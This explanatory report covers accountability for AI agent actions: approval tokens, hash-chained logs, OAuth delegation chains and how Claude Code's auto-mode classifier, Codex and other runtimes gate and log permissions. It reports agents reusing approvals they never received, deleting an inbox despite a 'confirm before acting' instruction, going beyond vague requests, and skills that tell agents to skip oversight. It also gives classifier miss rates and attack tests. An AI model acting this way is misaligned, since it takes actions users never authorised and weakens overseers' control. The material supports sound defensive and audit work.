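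In 18 of 19 recorded runs, a second agent acted on permission that only the main agent had received. Wang designed a token that ties an approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope of the permission and expiry time. When Wang replayed the runs with the token in place, it blocked the second agent in all 18. It also blocked all 20 runs in which an agent used a permission from an earlier session, although Wang had simulated the earlier session.

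The token stopped almost no side effects. An approved command can start other programs whose effects go beyond what was approved. In one test this happened in all 20 runs, and the token stopped none of them. In another it happened in 9 of 20, and the token stopped one. The command that ran was nearly always exactly the one the person had approved, so the token had no mismatch to detect.

Sam could run into the same problem. Many databases can delete linked records automatically. If the company has turned this on, deleting 412 suppliers might also delete their contracts, and the hash would still match.

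Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that proof that a request was authorized does not prove that the system executed that same request. Closing this gap, they argue, takes evidence from the moment of execution, such as a verifiable receipt. The result in Sam's record should therefore come from the database instead of the agent, and it should list every deleted record, not only the suppliers.

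A database can do better than a receipt by carrying out the deletion provisionally, counting everything affected, and making the change permanent only if the count matches what Sam approved. But many consequential actions, such as emailing a customer, don't allow a trial run.

### How payment mandates compare

Payments are a more complete example because shops and banks already need evidence for disputes. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an agent prove to a shop that a person authorized a purchase. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on standardizing the protocol continues at FIDO, an industry alliance that develops authentication standards.

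In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the proof of approval consists of mandates, which are signed statements of what the person authorized. The shop first signs the final cart. The person then sees the cart and approves two mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code with no language model. The Checkout Mandate goes to the shop and covers what the person is buying. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. Both include a hash of the signed cart, so neither works for a cart with a different price.

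The shop and the payment processor return receipts that contain the hash of the mandate they received. Nobody can sign a result in advance, so the person signs before the purchase, the shop signs after it, and the hash links the two. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the cart, the mandates and the receipts are consistent.

The person can also authorize a purchase in advance by signing an "open" mandate, which sets conditions such as a price limit and includes the agent's public key. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the final "closed" mandate itself, and the shop checks the purchase against the conditions. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time, and a sample open mandate in the documentation lasts an hour.

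If the supplier database worked like this, Sam could sign a closed mandate for the exact list, as in the record above, or an open one that lets the agent delete up to 500 suppliers with no orders in the past six months and no unpaid invoices. In October, the seasonal suppliers might well meet those conditions. The record would then prove that Sam set the rule and that the agent chose the suppliers, but not that Sam approved deleting any particular one.

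AP2 lets either the person or the company that provides the agent sign a mandate. If the company signs, it uses its own key after getting the person's consent. The shop then has to trust that company, much as a service has to trust an OAuth server.

Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's checks rejected every attempt they made to misuse the binding. AP2's sample approval screen was weaker because it shows the merchant's name, which another merchant may share, while the mandate binds the merchant's ID. The researchers also found that a spending limit applies across several purchases only if the developer keeps a running total.

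PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer had authorized an agent to do.

### Detecting later changes to the log

Sam's signature would expose a change to the list of suppliers, but it does not cover the whole record, and it cannot reveal that someone has deleted the record altogether. A hash chain helps with both. Each entry in the log gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

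h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table below shows a chain of three records, with short invented codes in place of real hashes. The last column shows what the hashes become if someone edits record 2 to name Dana as the approver.

| i | Record r(i) | Original h(i) | h(i) after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana gives the agent the task | a1f3 | a1f3 |
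| 2 | Sam approves 412 deletions | 7c20 | 04d8 |
| 3 | The database deletes 412 suppliers | e95b | b66e |

If the culprit changes only the text of record 2, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 04d8, while the log still contains 7c20. The culprit could replace 7c20 with 04d8, but then record 3's hash, e95b, would no longer match, because it was computed from 7c20. To hide any edit, the culprit must recompute every later hash as well.

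A computer can do that quickly, even with three million records. Once the culprit has also replaced e95b with b66e, the log is consistent, and an auditor with nothing else to compare it with will find nothing wrong. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the culprit cannot change it, such as a system with a different administrator. If the copy is e95b and the log now ends in b66e, someone has rewritten the log. An auditor also needs the copy to detect a missing final record, because deleting record 3 would leave a shorter but valid chain.

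The company has to save new copies regularly, because anyone can still rewrite records added since the last copy without being caught. Kodathala and colleagues add a secret key to the hash function in their gateway's log, so only someone with the key can recompute the chain. That protects the log from most people in the company but not from whoever holds the key.

A hash chain can show that a record has changed, but it can't restore the original, so the company still needs backups. It also can't show whether a record was true when it was logged. If the approval service logged Dana's click as Sam's, the chain would preserve the mistake.

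### What no signature proves

Suppose an auditor checks the record a year later and every check succeeds. The signature came from Sam's passkey, the hash matches the command the database ran, the agent used the approval only once and before it expired, and nobody has altered the log. The auditor can be confident that Sam's device approved the deletion of exactly those 412 suppliers. But the record also shows that the request appeared at 13:58:32 and Sam approved it nine seconds later, which is too little time to review them all. A longer gap would prove little, since Sam might have spent it on something else.

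Liu and colleagues intend their evidence to provide, among other things, "timestamped proof that the user reviewed and approved the operation." The timestamp is good evidence that the user approved the operation, but hardly evidence that the user reviewed it.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that their gateway runs only what the person approved. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the screen, not from the agent's explanation. When they removed that assumption, Tamarin found a case in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, but the real payment is 500 to an attacker. The person believes the description and approves, and the resulting signature is valid for the payment of 500.

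## Tracing an action back through a chain of agents

Sam's approval record covers one agent deleting supplier records. The three standing payments take a longer route. Suppose the purchasing agent can't cancel payments, so it gives the job to a finance agent. The finance agent looks up the payments and tells a banking agent to cancel them in the company's payment system:

```
Dana → agent-purch-02 → agent-fin-01 → agent-bank-01 → payment system
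```

This sequence is a delegation chain. If the banking agent cancels the wrong payment, an investigator has to follow the chain back to Dana and find out what each party had permission to do.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues argued that when a person delegates authority to an agent, other parties should be able to authenticate the delegation, check its limits and audit it later. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska rate that framework as only partly covering chains of several agents, which cause most of the difficulty.

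### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to a protected directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler's permission let it overwrite the company's billing information.

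The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for each file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and permits its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it to give.

The finance agent could make the same mistake. Its account can cancel any payment in the company, while Dana may cancel only payments to suppliers. If Dana's agent asks it to cancel a payroll transfer, the finance agent might do so with its own account, and the payment system would accept the command. To prevent this, Dana's agent has to pass Dana's authority along with the request.

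### Exchanging Dana's token

The main standard for passing authority along is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from 2020. In it, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Dana gets a token that identifies only her, so the service can't tell the two apart. An agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity, and its token names both of them. Delegation takes these steps:

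1. The purchasing agent obtains a token that identifies Dana, called the subject token.
2. It also obtains a token that identifies itself, called the actor token.
3. It sends both to the authorization server, along with the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants, known as the scope.
4. The server checks both tokens. Dana's token may contain a `may_act` field naming who may act for her, which the server can use to refuse anyone else.
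5. The server issues a new token with Dana in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field.

If the agent leaves out the actor token, it can only get an impersonation token. Even if it sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties, so a company has to configure that policy.

The purchasing agent presents its new token when it calls the finance agent. The finance agent uses that as the subject token in an exchange of its own, and the banking agent does the same one step later. The final token might look like this:

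```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1792160021,
  "scope": "payments:cancel",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-bank-01",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-fin-01",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-purch-02" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` is the agent making the call, and the most deeply nested one is the agent that Dana dealt with. An investigator can read the whole chain of agents from this token, which makes it much better than `user=svc-automation`.

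### What the nested names leave out

The token has one scope, which applies to the final call. If the purchasing agent told the finance agent to cancel only three particular payments, the token doesn't include that limit, so nobody can check whether the finance agent followed it. The scope could even have widened along the way. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that an agent may request and receive a wider scope than an earlier agent in the chain held.

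The authorization server writes the nested names and signs the token, and the agents sign nothing. If the finance agent's operator denies that the agent passed the job on, the only evidence in the token is the server's signed record.

Services that follow the standard also treat earlier actors as "informational only" and ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. So even if the company learned that an attacker controlled the finance agent, a payment system that followed the standard could not refuse the token just because the finance agent appeared in it. *AI Identity* (April 2026), a review of standards for agents, found no production-ready standard that let every service along a chain verify how authority had passed through several agents.

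### Drafts that record each handover

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose adding a list of delegation records to the token. The record of the last handover in Dana's chain could look like this:

```json
{
  "delegator_id": "spiffe://example.com/agent-fin-01",
  "delegatee_id": "spiffe://example.com/agent-bank-01",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1792159121,
  "scope": "payments:cancel:SP-101 payments:cancel:SP-102",
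  "root_evidence_ref": "consent-5512",
  "delegator_signature": "eyJhbGci...",
  "as_signature": "eyJhbGci..."
}
```

The finance agent and the authorization server both sign the record, including its scope. The server must refuse a handover that widens the scope, and the payment system must check that each record starts with the agent that received authority in the previous record. `root_evidence_ref` points to the evidence of Dana's original consent.

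The server can also pause a handover and ask the user. Liu and colleagues recommend this when the receiving agent is new to the user, the operation is high-risk (such as moving money or deleting data), or the chain enters another organization. Dana would then learn that a banking agent was involved before it canceled anything.

A company could follow the draft and still miss much of this, because the scope field is optional and the agent's signature is only recommended. In the simplest version, the records contain no scopes and the token contains only the final scope, so the payment system could not use the token to check whether authority had shrunk at each step. If the payment system accepts records without an agent's signature, a compromised server can forge a handover by leaving the signature out.

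Long chains are also a practical problem because each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes and many web proxies limit headers to about 8 KB. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest a default maximum of five handovers. The draft doesn't yet cover chains that split and rejoin, such as when two agents both give work to a third.

Donno and colleagues' experiment shows why the limits and the signatures matter. They built a chain of four parties that handled a made-up medical reimbursement, then tried 15 attacks, such as impersonating a sender, changing the amount or reusing an old request. The system rejected 14. In the attack that succeeded, they added permission to approve the reimbursement to the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The system accepted this because it checked who was in the chain and in what order, but not whether their permissions had grown.

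In a separate test, the hospital's agent held the secret key that the parties shared to protect the authorization. It raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, computed a new valid code with the key, and passed every check. The hospital's agent could not have done this if the patient's agent had signed the limit with a key of its own. The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time. The experiment used a fixed chain on one computer, so it provides little evidence about how such a system would handle agents that choose their own partners.

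Liu and colleagues report no tests of their draft, which is an individual submission and not an adopted standard. It expires on December 8, 2026 unless they renew it. It also has several rivals:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways of preserving the chain, some of which disclose only part of it. Their draft expires on December 17.
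- An April draft on the IETF (2026) site also defines six, and specifies when services may treat the nested names as authoritative. That version expired in October.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, seeks a consistent way to use `act` across different kinds of token. That version expired on November 1.

*AIP* (2026) argues against building on OAuth tokens at all and proposes an alternative called the Agent Identity Protocol. According to the paper, nobody can change a token of the usual OAuth format once an authorization server has signed it. To pass on less authority, an agent therefore needs a new token, and every organization in the chain needs such a server. The protocol instead uses a chain of tokens in which each handover carries its own limits and evidence of where they came from.

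### Authority can only shrink

Recording limits is useful only if something enforces them. In Tallam's design, an agent may pass on some or all of its permissions but may never add any. If K₀ is the set of permissions Dana makes available for the task, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the sets that the three agents receive, then at each handover

K(i+1) ⊆ Kᵢ.

The banking agent's effective permission, K*, is whatever appears in every set once the system has removed expired permissions:

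K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ K₃

Suppose Dana starts the task at 9:00 and makes her permissions available for an hour:

| Party | Permissions for this task | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | read suppliers, delete suppliers, read payments, cancel payments | 10:00 |
| Purchasing agent | read suppliers, read payments, cancel payments | 10:00 |
| Finance agent | read payments, cancel payments | 10:00 |
| Banking agent | cancel payments | 10:15 |

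At 9:50, only "cancel payments" is in all four sets, so that is all the banking agent may do. At 10:05, the first three sets are empty, so K* is empty too, even though the banking agent's own permission has ten minutes left.

Under Tallam's rule on time, a permission may not last longer than the one it came from. The finance agent's permission lasted 40 minutes and the one it passed to the banking agent lasted 30, so the handover followed the rule, even though the second permission, issued at 9:45, expired later. If every permission also had to expire no later than its parent, the intersection would always equal the last agent's set of unexpired permissions. Computing the intersection would still help catch handovers that had broken the rules.

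The rule protects against the confused deputy problem. The finance agent's own account can make payments as well as cancel them. If a forged invoice leads the purchasing agent to request a payment to a new supplier, the system refuses, because "make payments" isn't among the permissions Dana made available.

It can also be too strict. Hardy's compiler legitimately needed to write statistics to a file that its users couldn't change, and the finance agent may need to update a ledger that Dana can't. The company could authorize that work through a separate chain, starting with whoever runs the ledger. But then the agent has authority from two sources again and must specify which one it is using for each call.

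A set of permissions can be harmful even if each permission is reasonable. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Tallam gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email but doesn't forbid using the two together to send confidential data outside the company. Removing permissions prevents this only if one of those two is removed. Tallam proposes adding rules that depend on what has already happened, such as forbidding outside email after an agent has read something confidential.

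Tallam built the part of the system that makes these decisions and reports that it limited authority correctly in every trial, taking less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees but has not formally proved them or tested the full system with live agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that several proposals agree on preserving the chain and narrowing authority at each handover, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

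### Checking a chain without a server

An OAuth service may have to check with the authorization server whether a token is still valid. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes Human Delegation Provenance, which lets anyone with the issuer's public key check the whole delegation chain offline.

The process starts with a token that identifies Dana and records what she authorized, partly in ordinary language. The issuer signs it, producing a root signature s₀. Each time an agent passes the task on, a new record, or "hop", goes on the end of the token, with the agent's identity, the time and a summary of the action. The signature on hop n covers everything before it:

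sₙ = Sign(s₀, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, new hop)

Each earlier hop includes its own signature, so a change to one hop also invalidates the later ones, as in a hash chain.

The payment system makes seven checks, in order: the protocol version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, their signatures, the maximum number of hops, and whether the token belongs to the current session. It needs only the public key, the session's identifier and a clock.

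As with a hash chain, these checks don't reveal that someone has removed the last hop. To detect that the banking agent was missing, the payment system would have to compare the last remaining hop with the agent calling it.

In the current version, the issuer signs every hop with its own key, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a handover, but not that the finance agent made it. To add a hop, an agent must also either contact the issuer or have a copy of its key, and an agent with a copy could forge Dana's authorization too. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version.

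The protocol records what Dana authorized but leaves enforcement to other software. An agent fooled by hidden instructions in a document can add a genuine hop with a misleading summary. Dalugoda has released working code and estimates that checking ten hops takes under two milliseconds, but reports no trial in a working business.

### Limits on the total

The intersection rule tests each action separately, which isn't enough to enforce a total spending limit. Suppose Dana's agent may spend $5,000 and asks two finance agents to pay $4,000 each at the same time. Each payment is within the limit, but together they exceed it.

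*Provable Authority*, ChainIT's white paper, deals with this by reserving money before anyone can spend it. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of Jane, a finance director whose company keeps a versioned record of who may act for it and within what limits. Under this record, Jane may approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and the agent may not pass this authority on.

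Late in the month, the agent has used $20,000 and has $5,000 left when two payment requests of $4,000 each arrive together. The system handles reservations one at a time, so it reserves $4,000 for one payment, bringing the total to $24,000, and refuses the other. If it only checked the balance for each request, it would approve both and the total would reach $28,000. Only a payment with a reservation can get the single-use credential that the payment system requires.

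If the agent then proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and a second approver can authorize that payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's own limits, so the same $5,000 cap applies to its next proposal.

This design also connects Jane's approval to the company's decision to give her that power, which a chain starting with her name would leave out. But Blackburn and colleagues only specify the system and report no tests of it, and ChainIT sells products based on it.

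### Agents that no person started

Dana's chain is fairly easy to trace because she typed a request. If the supplier cleanup instead runs automatically on the first of every month, nobody is present to supply a subject token. The company might put a service account in the `sub` field, but then the chain ends at software.

Blackburn and colleagues treat a schedule as a way for an organization to start an action, not as a source of authority, so the system still has to find the authority in the organization's records. The trail for the monthly cleanup should therefore lead to the person who approved the schedule, the version they approved and the limits they set.

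Tallam forbids permissions with no end date. A long-running agent instead gets a short permission, and a controller renews it at intervals and logs each renewal. If the controller is a program, a person may make only one decision in a year of renewals. A company that wants somebody to reconsider the schedule needs to require that a person renew the permission from time to time.

The same approach works when another system starts the agent. For example, accounting software might report that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and the agent might begin canceling payments to that supplier. The report prompted the agent to act, but the authority came from whoever approved that response, so the trail needs to record both.

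### Stopping a chain that is already running

Suppose Dana realizes at 9:50 that one of the three payments is for insurance and withdraws her authority. The banking agent may still have a valid token, because under the token exchange standard, revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens issued from it.

Tallam's intersection wouldn't detect this on its own, because each set records the permissions a party held at the handover. If Dana has since lost a right, that right stays in K₀ until it expires.

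Liu and colleagues' draft requires that withdrawing the original authority invalidate every token derived from it. If the purchasing agent withdraws only its handover to the finance agent, the banking agent loses its authority as well. To detect withdrawals, services must use at least one of three methods: relying on tokens that last only 5 to 15 minutes, asking the server about each token in the chain, or subscribing to revocation notices. If services relied only on 15-minute tokens, the banking agent could cancel the insurance payment almost 15 minutes after Dana tried to stop it. Human Delegation Provenance has no central list of revoked tokens, and its tokens last 24 hours by default, although Dalugoda recommends minutes for sensitive uses.

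Blackburn and colleagues would let a service rely on a saved copy of the status only while

current time − time of the copy ≤ min(limit for the level of risk, limit in the policy).

High-risk payments would need a live check with a server, which is reasonable because the delay is small compared with the cost of a wrong payment. But revocation can't undo a cancellation the payment system has already carried out.

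If Sam resigns in December, the deletion Sam approved in October was still authorized, and the record should keep Sam's name. Blackburn and colleagues handle this by never editing the record of a grant and by checking separately whether the grant is still valid. The company also has to keep old public keys and old versions of its authority records so that an auditor can check Sam's approval as of October.

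Standing rules that Sam approved are harder, because they continue to authorize new actions. It is safer to suspend them until Sam's successor has reviewed and adopted them, and to record the successor's name from then on. If the company let the rules run until they expired, nobody who still works there would have agreed to what the agents are doing.

### Chains that cross companies

In the example so far, one company runs everything. If the bank operates the banking agent, the company's authorization server can't issue a token for the bank's systems. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, the company's server instead issues a signed grant containing the delegation records, and the finance agent passes this grant to the bank's agent. The bank's authorization server checks the grant and issues a local token with the same or a narrower scope.

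The bank has to trust the company's signing key. Detailed policies can also be so complex that no program can reliably tell whether one is narrower than another. In those cases, the draft lets the bank accept the company's assurance that authority didn't grow.

The draft is also inconsistent about signatures. In one passage, services are supposed to check each record with the key of the server that issued it, but in another, the receiving server re-signs the earlier records. If the bank replaced the company's signatures with its own, a later investigator would have to trust the bank about what the company had signed. The company should therefore keep its own copy of the grant.

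Even Dana's name can be ambiguous, because "dana" may refer to someone else at the bank. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires the `sub` field to contain the user's identifier at the service receiving the request. An optional field can hold the user's identifier in the agent's system. Without it, an investigator needs a table that matches the two identifiers.

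The full chain would also tell the bank which agents the company uses and how they work together. The delegation draft suggests pseudonyms, which could differ for each outside company.

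## How agent software asks for, grants and logs permission

Limits on a delegation chain work only if software checks them before an action happens. For most agents, much of this checking happens in the runtime, the software that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. The runtime can allow a call, refuse it, or pause and ask a person for approval, so it also determines whether there is any approval to record.

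### One command, from proposal to execution

Suppose Dana uses Claude Code for the supplier cleanup. The agent writes a script that deletes the 412 suppliers and proposes to run it with the shell command `python3 retire_suppliers.py`.

The runtime first compares the command with the standing rules in its settings. Anthropic's documentation describes deny rules, which block a call, ask rules, which force a prompt, and allow rules, which let a call run without one. A company's settings might include these:

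```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(dropdb:*)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push:*)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test:*)"]
  }
}
```

The deny rule blocks `dropdb`, a command that deletes a whole database. Dana's script could empty the supplier table just as thoroughly, but the rule doesn't match her command because it checks only the command's text, not what the script does.

If no rule determines the outcome, it depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the runtime shows Dana the command and waits for her answer. In auto mode, a permission classifier (a model that decides in place of a person) reviews the command. In bypass mode, nearly everything runs unless a deny rule blocks it.

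Dana's answer can cover more than the command on the screen. In recent versions, the prompt may offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves this command and leaves later ones in the session to the classifier. Dana could also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally switches between modes but approves the plan when the agent has presented one for approval. A reader couldn't identify either case from a record containing only "approved".

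Once the command runs, a sandbox can limit what it reaches. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's optional sandbox, which isolates shell commands from the network and from most of the computer's files. With the sandbox on, Dana's script might not be able to reach the production database even if she approved it. But the sandbox doesn't check actions against what she wanted, so the script could still delete useful files in her project folder.

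### Instructions and enforced limits

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case from earlier that year in which an AI safety director at Meta told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

Her instruction was text that the model was supposed to follow, and it didn't. With an ask rule, the runtime holds the call until a person answers, whatever the model does. A company can tell which kind of protection it has by asking what would happen if the model ignored the instruction. If the emails would be deleted, the company is relying on the model to comply.

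Other people's instructions can also undo Dana's. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million of the skills that agents load for particular tasks. They estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as "proceed without asking the user". In a sample they labeled by hand, 70% of such lines applied unconditionally. The one-in-seventeen estimate relies on an automated detector. In a test, the detector missed about 39% of the lines that loosened oversight, and about 30% of the lines it flagged did not loosen it.

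A skill can't switch off an ask rule, but it can tell the agent to bypass other safeguards, for example by saving code with the `--no-verify` option, which skips the team's automatic checks. Lines that tighten oversight were more common than lines that loosen it, but an agent can ignore the lines that tighten it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions. Administrators can turn it off for a whole company.

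The design comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March. It sorts calls into three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Tools that only read or search run without review, as does anything the user's own allow rules cover. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, because the team can check them later in version control, the system that keeps a history of changes to the code.
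3. **Everything else.** The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the starting of other agents.

Dana's agent can therefore write `retire_suppliers.py` unchecked but needs the classifier's permission to run it.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass outputs only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it doesn't flag the command, the command runs. Otherwise, a second pass reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

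In the March design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, since an attacker might have planted instructions in them. In Dana's case, the classifier would get her request and the script, because the agent wrote the script through a tool call. It would not get the purchase history, so it couldn't check whether the agent had picked the right suppliers. Anthropic has since added some context, such as whether a code repository is public.

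The classifier is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of some code, and the agent made a list of them and tried to delete them from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. By the same reasoning, it should block the deletion of 412 suppliers in Dana's example.

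When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the runtime goes back to asking a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run. According to the current documentation, the runtime also refuses a call if Anthropic's server reviews the session but returns no verdict on that call.

Auto mode also runs a check when one agent hands work to another. Without that check, the second agent's history would show the first agent's instruction as a message from the user, and the task would look fully authorized even if Dana had never asked for it.

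### How often the classifier is wrong

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of those, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the benign actions. The second stage prevents most needless interruptions but lets more unauthorized actions through.

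The 17% miss rate represents about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

Later tests used different kinds of harmful action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a stress test that uses deliberately ambiguous requests. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests calls that a task doesn't need. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers harm hidden inside programs that the user asked the agent to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several more tests, including one with Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

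| Test | What the classifier should have stopped | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions beyond what the user authorized | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions that went too far on an ambiguous request | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | Dangerous commands from a study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic and Apollo, August | Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | 7% |
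| Sharma and colleagues, September | Calls a task did not need, weighted by harm | 30% |
| Wu and colleagues, October | Harm hidden inside a program | 63% of tasks ended in harm |

AmPermBench has the highest figure partly because 36.8% of the agents' 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. For instance, an agent might edit the system's state file if the usual cleanup command wasn't available. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among the 160 it did review, and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose requests whose scope or risk was unclear, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use but a better one to vague requests like Dana's.

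Sharma and colleagues used tasks such as updating a rent payment, which differ from the coding work that Claude Code is mainly for. Their score gives an irreversible payment 27 times the weight of a harmless but unnecessary read. By the same measure, a list of permitted tools with no limits on how the agent used them would have let through 36%, so auto mode was only slightly stricter. Auto mode refused only four to eight of 316 legitimate calls in each run.

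Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the product's own rate may differ. In one task, the user asked for a database update with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. The classifier allowed the command because neither it nor the request mentioned deletion. A better-written prompt wouldn't help much, because the classifier never received the file containing the relevant information.

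Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated environment, reports the changes to a model, and undoes them if the model rejects them. Used inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier, it reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm to 6.9%. This works only for changes that software can undo, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run.

The Apollo figure improved from 12% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so the result is mostly due to the models, not the classifier.

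### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. When a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), for example, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

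While setting up their test, Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode allowed every call they tried when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. That is partly how it should work, since the user is the person with authority. But in an automated run, the "user" may be a script, and the trail then needs to show who wrote it. Anthropic has added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve, even on request. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

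Agents can misjudge which action a user has authorized. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user may have meant a different job, and the one the agent picked could have belonged to someone else.

A trail for any of these actions could lead back to a real person who gave a real instruction. It would be misleading unless it also kept the person's exact words, because an investigator needs to compare what the person said with what the agent did.

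### How Codex, LangGraph and Bedrock Agents differ

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on its sandbox, where commands run without network access by default. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic reviewer handles only requests to go outside the sandbox. Dana's script could delete files in the workspace without review, but it would need permission to contact the production database.

The reviewer also gets different information. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), it reads the user's messages, the agent's messages and earlier commands, and it can open relevant files, so it could inspect a script that somebody else had written. But the agent's explanations might persuade it. Anthropic removed such explanations to try to avoid that risk. As of late 2025, Codex could export its permission decisions to a company's own logging system, with the account's email address where available,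 but someone had to turn this on.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, leaves developers to build the approval process. In late 2025, a developer could call a function named `interrupt`, which saved the agent's state and paused the program until the application sent an answer. The company running the agent could retrieve the saved state from its own database. But the state would include the identity of the person who answered only if the application had checked it and included it in the answer. When the program resumed, it restarted the interrupted step from the beginning, so a step that sent an email before pausing would send it again.

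Bedrock Agents, Amazon's hosted service, had a built-in confirmation setting at that time. If a developer turned it on for an action, the service sent the proposed call to the company's application, which confirmed or refused it. Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, could record these exchanges if administrators enabled it. The log identified the account that had called the service, typically the application's own. As with LangGraph, the company had to record Sam's name itself.

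### What Claude Code logs

Claude Code can export a detailed log, but only if someone turns it on. An administrator can turn it on for every user and fix where the data goes. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the administrator should also lock the setting that selects each type of export. Otherwise a developer or a settings file in a code repository could switch the log off.

An entry for a permission decision contains fields like these, with invented values:

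```
event.name   tool_decision
user.email   dana@example.com
prompt.id    5e0c...
tool_name    Bash
decision     accept
source       user_temporary
```

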